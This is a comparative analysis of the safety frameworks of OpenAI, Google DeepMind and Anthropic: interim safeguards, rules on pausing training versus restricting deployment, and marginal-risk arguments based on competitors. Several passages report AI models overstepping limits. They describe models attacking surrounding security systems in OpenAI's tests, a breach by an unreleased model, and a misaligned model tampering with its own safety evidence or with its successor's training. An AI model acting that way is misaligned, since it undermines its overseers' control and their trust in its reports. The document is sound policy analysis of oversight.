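OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. In the framework itself, these mostly concern evidence. OpenAI has to identify how a severe harm could occur, choose a safeguard for each route, and decide how to measure the safeguard and how well it must perform. It then compiles a Safeguards Report, which also covers the remaining risk and any notable limitations. OpenAI no longer repeats the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on, a practice it now calls flawed.

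If the Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend "potential alternative deployment conditions" or better safeguards. Either option must still sufficiently minimise the risk, so the framework does not allow a separate, lower interim standard. Anthropic's old test similarly required any substitute to meet the full standard.

OpenAI has considerable freedom in choosing safeguards, because it describes its list of them as illustrative and not a definitive checklist. To show that it has dealt with misuse, it can rely on one or more of three claims: that the model resists attempts to extract dangerous help, that monitoring will stop offenders in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. If a model is still vulnerable to jailbreaks, OpenAI could release it to a small group of vetted customers and widen access later. If evidence of a model's alignment is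 incomplete, OpenAI could restrict its internet access and credentials. These would be interim measures, although OpenAI does not call them that. OpenAI has less freedom on security, because it lists practices that it "will require" for High models and does not mention alternatives.

Astra's release plans fit this pattern. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI judged that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for release, but it planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to only a small group of testers at first. It also expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. As in Anthropic's examples, users would face blunt safeguards until OpenAI refined them. But because OpenAI's framework has no category of interim measures, the company did not have to identify which protections were temporary or commit to what would replace them.

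The single standard is least helpful when a safeguard fails after release. Under the framework, OpenAI commits to check any reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected and to review whether they are still sufficient. If a risk develops rapidly, the Safety Advisory Group can fast-track its review while its chair coordinates an "immediate reaction as needed" with the leadership. OpenAI does not have to withdraw the model during the review, whereas Anthropic once promised to do so if it had no adequate substitute for the missing safeguards. Since 2025, OpenAI has also given safety drills less priority in favour of continuous red-teaming.

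The framework names no interim measure that would let OpenAI avoid the halt in development at the Critical level.

### Google DeepMind's response plans

Google DeepMind's framework used to mention a hold explicitly. Under the first version, from May 2024, if a model reached the early-warning test scores before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. The aim was that no model would reach a critical capability level (CCL) without appropriate security, or be deployed at that level without appropriate deployment safeguards.

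Even this was not an unconditional promise to stop, because additional protocols, such as a more precise test, could replace the hold. Such a test could justify continuing for a while if it showed that the model was some distance from the critical capability level (CCL), though it would not protect anything by itself.

Version 2.0 weakened the wording. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that if readily available safeguards might not be sufficient, its response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until it could apply adequate ones. Google DeepMind dropped the sentence from version 3.0, seven months later, and did not restore it in version 3.1.

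Google still draws up a response plan after an alert. The glossary to version 3.1 describes these plans as preparation for "future models reaching a CCL". They are meant to prevent a period in which a model has reached a CCL but the safeguards are missing, and the framework does not say what a plan should contain if that has already happened.

Other parts of Google's framework partly fill the gap. Google's governance body must accept the remaining risk before the company deploys a model externally. That assessment can take into account the size of the deployment. A small private release may pose much less risk than a public one, so limited access can make up for weaker safeguards, much as it can at OpenAI.

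For security, Google allows a more open-ended substitute. It can go ahead with security below the level it recommends for a CCL if it "otherwise" assesses that security as adequate, for example because its existing protections match those that other developers apply to similar models. Anthropic's old test instead compared a substitute with the missing protection. Google sets no date for reaching the recommended level.

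Version 3.1 tightened the conditions for going ahead in one respect. In version 3.0, Google listed them after the words "for example", which suggested that other grounds might also be enough. Version 3.1 drops those words. Google also used to ask whether safeguards had brought the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk", which was circular. The corresponding condition now refers to an "acceptable level" of remaining risk.

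### Who defines "acceptable", and for how long

All of these provisions rely on the company's own judgment of how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's old policy at least had a reference point for this. The company designed its required safeguards to bring risk down to acceptable levels, so the acceptable interim risk was in effect whatever risk would remain under ASL-3. Google's glossary refers to acceptable levels "as determined by" its capability levels, but those describe what a model can do, not how much risk may remain. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the model's abilities, the possible harms, the safeguards and the risk already posed by other developers' models, and the leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

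METR (2025) observed that there was "no consensus or clear framework" for deciding what level of risk is acceptable. The GovAI paper similarly criticizes Google's terms "significant" and "severe" as vague. Vagueness is a serious problem when a company both sets the acceptable level of risk and judges whether it has reached it, because outsiders then have little basis for finding a breach. Anthropic's annual outside review would not have helped with the old clause, because it covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good enough.

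None of the three companies has set a maximum length for the interim period. Anthropic committed to act "promptly", but an interim measure could remain for as long as the ASL-3 safeguards were missing. Google DeepMind's former hold would have lasted until adequate safeguards were available. The fixed periods in Anthropic's current policy apply to publishing reports, not to closing gaps in protection. A company with a deadline might declare an unfinished safeguard complete to meet it. It could avoid that by setting a date to review the interim measure instead, but none of the policies requires one.

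The developers argue for flexibility because they cannot know in advance which protections will work. Google says that it cannot always anticipate the right safeguards for models beyond the current frontier, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk to balance safety with innovation. OpenAI notes that many of the techniques it lists need further research. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid. A strict list can also make an emergency worse. If only the listed safeguard counts, a company that could block dangerous answers within an hour would not satisfy its rule by doing so, and may have to choose between withdrawing the model and breaking the rule.

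These are good reasons to be flexible about the type of safeguard, but weaker reasons to leave the level of protection open. Anthropic's old clause separated the two by allowing any faster or simpler measure that gave equally strong protection. This test was imperfect because the ASL-3 standard had no pass mark, but the executives did know what they had to compare a substitute with.

Anthropic concedes part of the critics' point in version 3.4. It writes that relying on arguments for safety leaves flexibility, but that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment and mitigation. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation, but until someone has that authority, each developer judges its own substitutes for missing safeguards.

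## Rules for continued training and rules for deployment

A developer that lacks both the required safeguards for a model and an adequate interim measure must decide whether to train the model further, store its weights, let its own staff and systems use it, or release it to the public. Each activity gives different people access to the model and carries different risks. The frameworks usually require more before a release than before further training, but they differ on how much more.

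### Anthropic's former pause on training

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy explicitly restricted training. If a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard and Anthropic did not yet meet it, the company would not train models with "comparable or greater capabilities", meaning those with at least as much effective compute. Anthropic would compare the new model with the one that needed the standard during pretraining, the first main stage of training. If the new model reached the same level, Anthropic would pause its training until it had met the standard and established that the standard was sufficient for that model.

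Anthropic could restart training once it had good security, even if it still lacked the ASL-3 safeguards against misuse. Those safeguards mainly restrict what users can get out of a model, and a model in pretraining has no users.

The rule compared a new model with an earlier one, so it did not directly address the first model to cross a threshold partway through its own training. It probably covered that case, because any further training would produce a model at least as capable as the one that already needed the standard. It is less clear how the rule applied to stages after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. The ban referred to training in general, but Anthropic described only how it would monitor pretraining.

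A half-trained model can still be stolen during a pause because it remains on the company's servers. Version 2.2 therefore also covered storage, allowing Anthropic to "deploy or store" a model above a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. Without them, the fallback was to keep the model on an isolated network or, failing that, to delete it.

Anthropic's deployment standards also covered use by its own employees, though with lighter requirements. A generally available product had to pass intensive red-teaming, while internal use required access controls and monitoring.

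These rules best fitted the lower weapons threshold, which required both ASL-3 standards. For a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case on misalignment, but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Training could continue once the security was in place, even without the affirmative case. The two highest thresholds required ASL-4 safeguards, which the pause rule did not mention. Anthropic had promised to describe those safeguards before training a model that reached either threshold, so if it had expected a model to reach one, it could not have trained that model until it had described them.

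### What version 3.4 permits

Anthropic's current policy does not require training to pause when security falls short, and it does not restrict storage. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development and deployment plans when they approve a Risk Report.

Anthropic promises to delay "AI development and deployment" in two situations that depend on its competitors. The promise covers both training and release, but only for models that cross the threshold for automated research. Crossing either weapons threshold does not trigger it, however dangerous the model is. Outside the two situations, Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Its decision to delay pretraining its next model fits that looser wording, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the delay among the company's voluntary actions.

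For internal deployment, the policy mostly requires Anthropic to explain its decisions. A Risk Report must cover an internally deployed model if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that it has deployed a model with significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must then discuss how Anthropic decided to deploy the model and whether that decision still appears reasonable.

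Anthropic can therefore start using such a model internally and justify the decision afterwards. If the only new danger is that the model could help with weapons, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to report on internal use at all.

### OpenAI's halt at the Critical level

OpenAI has set separate thresholds for deployment and further training since its first framework in 2023, an approach the blogger thezvi welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. In Version 2, the High threshold mainly restricts deployment, and the Critical threshold also restricts development.

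OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a model rated High, but does not require training to stop if they are missing. It can use a model rated High in biology internally without safeguards against misuse. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", but the framework does not define that term, so OpenAI could presumably start without them by giving a small group of staff access.

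The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against it. A provision outside the main table reduces this gap by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for High or Critical models in any of the three areas. It applies if the model can carry out a long series of actions without human direction, well enough to cause a High-level threat. The critique also objects that the framework gives little detail on how much assurance safeguards must provide, which would weaken such a report.

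For all three areas, the framework's table instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the most explicit order to stop development in the three current frameworks. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", but the main text also requires safeguards during development at the Critical level.

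OpenAI has to write an adequate standard for safeguards, and then have enough of those safeguards working, before it resumes development. The table alone requires only the written standard, but the main text also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

The framework does not define "further development". The phrase could mean only training that makes the model more capable, or it could also include safety tests and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. If it includes this safety work, OpenAI could not use the model to develop some of the safeguards it needs. The framework also leaves open whether a halt covers only the model that crossed the threshold or also other models of similar ability.

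OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the separate document on its legal duties, is also firmer about deployment. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for "continued development and internal use". The document does not specify whether development must stop when the risk is too high. It covers internally deployed models only in some cases, for the risk that models get round human oversight.

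### Google's separate conditions for security and use

Google applies its security condition to both development and deployment. For a model at a CCL, Google accepts either one only if the security meets the recommended level or the company otherwise judges it adequate. Deployment mitigations, such as monitoring and refusal training, apply to fewer activities:

- For the misuse CCLs, Google requires them "only for external deployment".
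- For the AI research CCLs, it also requires them for high-risk internal deployment.
- For further development, it requires them in neither case.

Google's framework allows general release only after the company's governance body accepts a safety case, which must give convincing evidence that the safeguards work. Further development requires only security that Google judges adequate. The framework describes when the risk of further development is acceptable but includes no instruction to stop if it is not. Earlier versions at least mentioned putting development on hold.

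Because Google divides its rules by type of risk, they differ from OpenAI's on cyberattacks. Google classes its cyber CCL as a misuse risk, so reaching it does not by itself require deployment mitigations for internal use. OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use even at its lower cyber threshold. Google would require such safeguards for internal use of a model with the same hacking skills only if the model had also reached an AI research CCL or the tracked level for stealth.

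### A 12-week training run

Suppose a developer plans a 12-week training run. The model crosses a threshold at the end of week 6, but the required safeguards, including security, are not ready until the end of week 16. The developer recognises the crossing at once and has no interim measures. It wants to keep training, give its staff access to early versions and release the model as soon as possible.

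During weeks 1 to 6, the model is below the threshold and all four texts generally permit training, but some restrictions can begin early. Under RSP 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit training of a model just below the threshold. OpenAI requires additional safeguards during development for a model that it forecasts will reach Critical, so an accurate forecast could lead it to stop the run before week 6.

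The table covers weeks 7 to 16. Training takes up the first six, and the other three activities could take place at any time in the period.

| Text and threshold | Further training, weeks 7–12 | Storing the weights, weeks 7–16 | Internal use, weeks 7–16 | Public release, weeks 7–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.2, known weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| RSP 2.2, entry-level AI research | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
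| RSP 3.4, known weapons | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Contrary to Anthropic's plan, but not clearly forbidden |
| RSP 3.4, automated research | Permitted, unless competitors' position requires delay | Permitted | Permitted with a published explanation, unless competitors' position requires delay | Permitted with a published explanation, unless competitors' position requires delay |
| OpenAI, High | Requires security controls, but no order to halt | Requires security controls | Permitted in biology and self-improvement; forbidden on a large scale in cybersecurity | Forbidden |
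| OpenAI, Critical | Forbidden | No specific rule, but requires security controls | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Google, misuse CCLs | Permitted if Google judges security adequate | Same condition | Same condition | Forbidden |
| Google, fully automated AI research CCL | Permitted if Google judges security adequate | Same condition | High-risk use forbidden; other use on the same condition | Forbidden |

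Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic would have paused the run for ten weeks, resumed it in week 17 and finished in week 22. It could have shortened the pause by completing the security work first. If it had met the ASL-3 Security Standard at the end of week 9, for example, training would have resumed in week 10 and ended in week 15. Staff and customers would still have had to wait for the misuse safeguards before using the model. The ban on storage would have been the most urgent problem in week 7, because Anthropic would have had to delete the half-trained model if it had no isolated network.

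The entry for AI research is "unclear" because, at that threshold, version 2.2 did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, the part of the policy that covered employees. Version 2.2 did require an affirmative case about misaligned models, which would be most relevant to internal use, but Anthropic did not specify whether staff had to stop using the model until the case was ready.

Under RSP 3.4, the run could finish on time in week 12 even though the security would not be ready until week 16. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so releasing the model in week 13 without them would depart from that plan, though Anthropic could treat the lapse as a temporary deviation and report it later. For automated research, if Anthropic was already using the model internally and recognised its greater risk at the end of week 6, the published analysis would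 be due in week 11, so the public would learn about the model more than five weeks before the safeguards were ready.

OpenAI's answer depends most on the capability level. At High, the run could end in week 12 and the model could be released in week 17 if OpenAI had the security controls it requires. In the example it does not have them, so continuing to train would break that requirement, even though the framework does not require a halt. At Critical, the run would stop at the end of week 6. If OpenAI wrote the Critical standard by week 9, the table's requirement to halt would no longer apply, but training could not resume until safeguards were sufficient. If that took until week 16, the run would finish in week 22, as under RSP 2.2.

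OpenAI's rules for a model that reaches High capability in self-improvement are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's table requires only security controls, which would allow a release as soon as those were ready, but the main text requires every High model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment. Our table above follows the main text because that is the general rule.

At Google, the run would continue if the company judged its existing security adequate, even if that security was below the recommended level. Throughout the ten weeks, staff could use a model that had reached a misuse CCL. The acceleration CCL is missing from the table because a model reaches it only after Google has used it to speed up AI development. Google would rarely have used a model this way halfway through its first training run, although early versions could already be doing research.

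The developer may not recognise the crossing immediately. Google and OpenAI may not test a model fully until shortly before deployment. If either company first tested the model fully in week 12, training would already be complete when its rules for a model above the threshold took effect. Anthropic's old tests could come earlier, but it allowed about a month for them. If they had begun at the end of week 6, most of the remaining training might have been over before the pause. A rule against training therefore depends much more on early testing than a rule against release does.

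### The case for restricting release more than training

An unreleased model reaches far fewer people than a released one. This matters most for weapons that a novice could build with a model's help, because the danger rises with the number of people who can use the model. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it argued that the threat at its lower weapons threshold involved large numbers of users having access to unguarded models, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. It also argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. Google similarly considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insider misuse of models at its misuse thresholds.

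A developer can also correct a mistake more easily before release. It can shut down an internal system within minutes, but after release, customers may already have acted on dangerous answers by the time it shuts the model down. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall them.

Another argument for allowing continued training is that developers need the model to build its safeguards. They have to test classifiers against its real answers, and they train refusals into the model itself. OpenAI credits new training techniques with making Astra refuse dangerous requests more often. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A complete ban on training once a model reaches a threshold might have prevented that work.

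This supports continuing some kinds of training but not necessarily the whole run. A developer could stop training for greater capability while continuing to train refusals and test the safeguards. OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2026, when it paused parts of Astra's training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. None of the frameworks makes this distinction in its rules on training, although it would answer much of the objection to a pause.

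Anthropic adds that if one careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections may set the pace. That argument would also apply to delaying a release, so it does not justify treating training more leniently than deployment.

### Theft, insiders and misaligned models

A thief gains as much from stealing an unreleased model as from stealing a released one. The model in the example is worth stealing from week 6, and more so after another six weeks of training. All three companies recognise this by applying security requirements to development, but RSP 3.4 no longer requires adequate security before training continues. Google's option to judge weaker security adequate because it matches that of other developers also protects poorly against theft. A thief can target whichever company protects its model least, and a company with weak security is no safer because others are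 equally weak.

The companies' confidence about insiders depends on the threat. Few employees will want to build a biological weapon, and the number with access is small. But internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products, as Anthropic notes in its recommendations for automated research. It recommends controls that apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO" and are strong enough to stop even malicious employees with the highest level of access from causing a catastrophe. This recommendation goes far beyond background checks, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it.

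Misalignment is the strongest objection to lenient rules inside a company, because a misaligned model can do harm without a malicious user. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to arise first in systems that AI companies use extensively themselves. A misaligned model used this way might influence how the company trains its successor or tamper with the evidence about its own safety. Before release, it may have more access to sensitive systems than any customer would give it. Anthropic also thought that sabotage by AI systems inside the company was the main danger at its old threshold for entry-level research. The pause rule would have done little to reduce that danger, because the pause ended once security against outside thieves was good enough.

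The Hugging Face breach showed that a model with no customers can still cause harm outside the company that built it. OpenAI later built tests that tempted models to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. The tests were artificial and the tasks very hard, so the figures do not measure how often either model would misbehave in ordinary use. Still, the results show that developers cannot assume a capable model will behave well just because it is unreleased.

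The line between training and use has also become harder to draw. In reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools with access to a network, so it can cause harm while it is still learning. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had considered these training runs and internal deployments its highest-risk work even before the breach. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored activity.

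Google exempts "further development" from deployment mitigations, which is hard to defend for this kind of training. A model practising research tasks with tools could pose much the same danger as one doing research for staff, but only the second may count as high-risk internal deployment. The exemption makes more sense for pretraining, when the model predicts data and takes no actions.

The leniency is best justified for misuse thresholds, provided the weights are secure. It is least justified for cyberattacks and automated research, because the model itself can cause harm. Google's stricter rule for internal use at its AI research thresholds and OpenAI's rule for High cyber models both partly follow this distinction. OpenAI's table goes against it for High models in self-improvement, requiring only security controls.

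OpenAI has begun to ask for more before training than its framework requires. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to a Chinese-language report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. If a newly discovered problem could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause all affected runs.

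By November, OpenAI was describing separate protections for each stage: sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment for public release. The September guidelines apply to frontier training whether or not a model has reached Critical, which would close much of the gap at High. OpenAI was implementing them internally and still working on a framework to codify them. The Preparedness Framework still did not require a safety case before a High model's next training run.

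## Lower requirements when competitors lack safeguards

A developer without adequate safeguards or a substitute for them can also defend going ahead by arguing that its competitors already impose the risk, so its own model adds little. Suppose anyone can download a competitor's model that gives novices real help with a biological weapon. A second company that blocks such help in its own product inconveniences its customers but hardly slows a terrorist, who can use the other model. This argument is based on the risk the company's model adds, called marginal risk, rather than the model's absolute risk.

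All three companies can take competitors' lack of safeguards into account in some form when they decide on their own. This matters less when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because they measure several thresholds against a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind measures misuse against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic measures help with new weapons against the best models of 2023. A model can therefore cross these thresholds even if many similar models are already on the market.

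### The competitor clause in Anthropic's older policy

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment that Williams and Freund of GovAI wrote in their own names, gives the policy's example of such an emergency, in which a bad actor is developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI could help to stop it.

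Version 2.0 broadened the clause, which remained in version 2.2 as a footnote. It allowed that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

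The footnote set no lower limit on the safeguards and did not require Anthropic to stay safer than the competitor. It also applied if a competitor was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards based on a forecast about another company's model. Anthropic attached the footnote to its rule on changing the policy, which suggests that it would have used the footnote by amending the policy.

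### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

In February 2026 Anthropic made this reasoning the basis of the whole policy. The policy describes a collective action problem, in which companies would be safer if they all held back but one company gains little by holding back alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and the least careful ones set the pace of development. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

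When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it gave three reasons why the old policy no longer worked. One was that its tests left a "zone of ambiguity". The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

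Another reason was that Anthropic could not count on regulation to bind its competitors, because governments had moved slowly and put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.

The remaining reason was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest thresholds. Anthropic's example was level 5 on RAND's security scale, which RAND calls "currently not possible". The example is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic recommends only about level 4 for the industry, even at its highest thresholds. However, the old policy had warned that automated research might need something stronger than ASL-4. Anthropic considered defining the higher standards so it could meet them easily, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It could also have set a demanding standard near level 4, below the level RAND calls currently not possible.

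The rewrite mainly affected safeguards that Anthropic had yet to build. The company had found ASL-3 feasible at a reasonable cost, and kept it.

### Marginal risk in version 3.4

The current policy defines a marginal-risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's own systems impose relatively less risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic must meet extra reporting duties if it judges the absolute risk from such systems across the industry to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead. Its Risk Report must then cover:

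- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, as far as it knows;
- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or developing more advanced ones;
- what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

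These duties are more detailed than those in the old footnote, but one of them is weaker. Anthropic used to promise to invest significantly in making the case for regulation, whereas now it has to describe the steps it took, and it could comply by reporting that it had done very little. But every Risk Report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, so Anthropic cannot publish only the small share of risk it attributes to itself.

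### The three scenarios of Appendix A

Anthropic's promises to delay are in Appendix A of the policy, in a table of three scenarios. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Scenario | What triggers it | What Anthropic must do | Does it require delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, unless Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
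| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, as needed, until it does so |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

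The appendix requires no delay in the situation that prompted the rewrite, in which several developers are close together and at least one lacks strong safeguards. This is because Anthropic is then not in the lead and not all of its competitors are safe. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models and three can show that theirs are safe. Because the fourth cannot, Anthropic's promise to delay until it matches the others no longer applies. Anthropic would still have to try to adopt any better safeguard that it could introduce at a similar cost.

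When Anthropic is in the lead, it may stop delaying once a competitor catches up, even if it still has no convincing argument that its model is safe. This follows from its view that pausing alone achieves little.

Appendix A also shifts the burden of proof. The older policy required Anthropic to add safeguards if it was unsure whether its own model was dangerous, but Appendix A does not require it to delay if it is unsure about its competitors. Companies rarely publish details of their unreleased models or their security, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

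### The dispute over the dropped pledge

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, led the development of version 3.0 and has defended it in a personal capacity. He had pushed for the change for about a year and takes significant responsibility for it. In 2023, he worked with METR on the original idea for such policies. In his view, the policies were never meant to make careful companies slow down while others carried on.

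Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could not have protected its models against state-backed attackers in the time available without pausing, possibly for years. He expects that in today's political climate such a pause would make the company look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in future, but doubts that anyone can define the circumstances in advance.

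He also describes enormous pressure inside the company to find that its models were below the thresholds, because any other finding could have forced it to stop. He does not think Anthropic's findings were unreasonable. This pressure may be the strongest argument for the change, because Anthropic judges its own models. The rewrite reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it, since a company in the lead would still have to delay if it declared its model highly capable.

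In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies' conduct on safety, published a list of complaints about Anthropic. One was that version 3 abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the change was necessary for flexibility, according to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also argued that a company can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively from the frontier.

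The two sides disagree partly about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky calls the old commitments to pause "implied", but the text was fairly explicit. Anthropic described version 2.2 as continuing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

The footnote about competitors had always made the pledge conditional, as Anthropic's defenders can point out. But Anthropic itself wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. If so, the condition had probably not been met, and the pledge still applied in full when Anthropic removed it.

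Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first and became more positive after studying the policy. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and they do not expect a Risk Report that admits to a high risk to do the same. They also note that Anthropic lost trust because it had let people believe the pledge was more binding than it was. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

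But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If the company had kept the pledge and then used its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They prefer an honest admission of the limits, together with Risk Reports and a published roadmap.

That argument is only partly convincing, because version 3.4 still lets Anthropic rely on marginal risk, so Anthropic keeps some of the same incentive. But it must now publish the absolute risk alongside the marginal risk, which makes a weak argument harder to hide.

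Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. For future safeguards, it now starts from a lower level and promises more only if it has a clear lead or its competitors do more. The two approaches could lead to the same result if everyone knew exactly what competitors were doing, but when nobody does, Anthropic now defaults to the weaker protection.

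### OpenAI's conditions for adjusting its safeguards

OpenAI has had a competitor provision since April 2025. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in the same capability area, such as cybersecurity, provided that it meets all of these conditions:

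- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's provision is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote because it requires more than a forecast about a competitor, and because OpenAI has to remain safer than that competitor. The second requirement still allows a large reduction in safeguards if the competitor is very careless, so OpenAI could meet it without being safe.

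The provision could also shorten OpenAI's halt in development at the Critical level, because a lower standard would be easier to specify and meet. The framework does not state whether a competitor's Critical model could have this effect.

OpenAI's ordinary process for approving safeguards has a larger weakness. For each deployment it reviews, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the threshold, along with public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI can therefore take a careless competitor into account without formally adjusting its requirements, and during this review it does not have to announce that it has done so or show that it remains safer than the competitor. The framework does not specify when a comparison with competitors belongs in the ordinary review and when it must meet the stricter conditions.

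### Google's dependence on the rest of the industry

Google states that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. It describes its recommended security levels as the minimum that the field should apply, and expects them to be "of limited social utility" if only some developers follow them. It emphasises that the whole field must adopt level 4 security for fully automated AI research, and does not promise to adopt it alone.

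These statements do not suspend any duty by themselves, but other parts of the framework apply the idea. Google may adjust its recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Google can also treat security as adequate if it matches that of other developers.

Google also considers competitors when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold. It reasons that if another public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google does not list this factor for releasing a model that has reached a threshold for automated AI research, so for those models it can use the argument to justify weaker security but apparently not weaker deployment mitigations.

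Google attaches fewer conditions than OpenAI. It doesn't have to announce that a competitor's weaker safeguards influenced its decision, and it can match other developers without doing better than them.

The security argument is reasonable if a competitor has published its model weights, since a thief would gain little by stealing similar ones from Google. But if the competitor has only guarded its weights badly, a theft from Google could give criminals their first access to such a model. Google's framework does not distinguish between these cases.

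### Three developers who cite one another

A simple case shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose developers A, B and C each have a model that can help a well-funded group create a new biological weapon, and none has safeguards strong enough to stop such a group. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 6% a year if at least one of the models lacks such safeguards, and 1% if all three have them.

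Developer A works out what would happen if it alone added the safeguards. Attackers would switch to B or C, so the chance would stay at 6%. A concludes that its marginal risk is zero and goes ahead without them. B and C reach the same conclusion. Each is correct about its own model, but together the three companies are responsible for five percentage points of avoidable risk.

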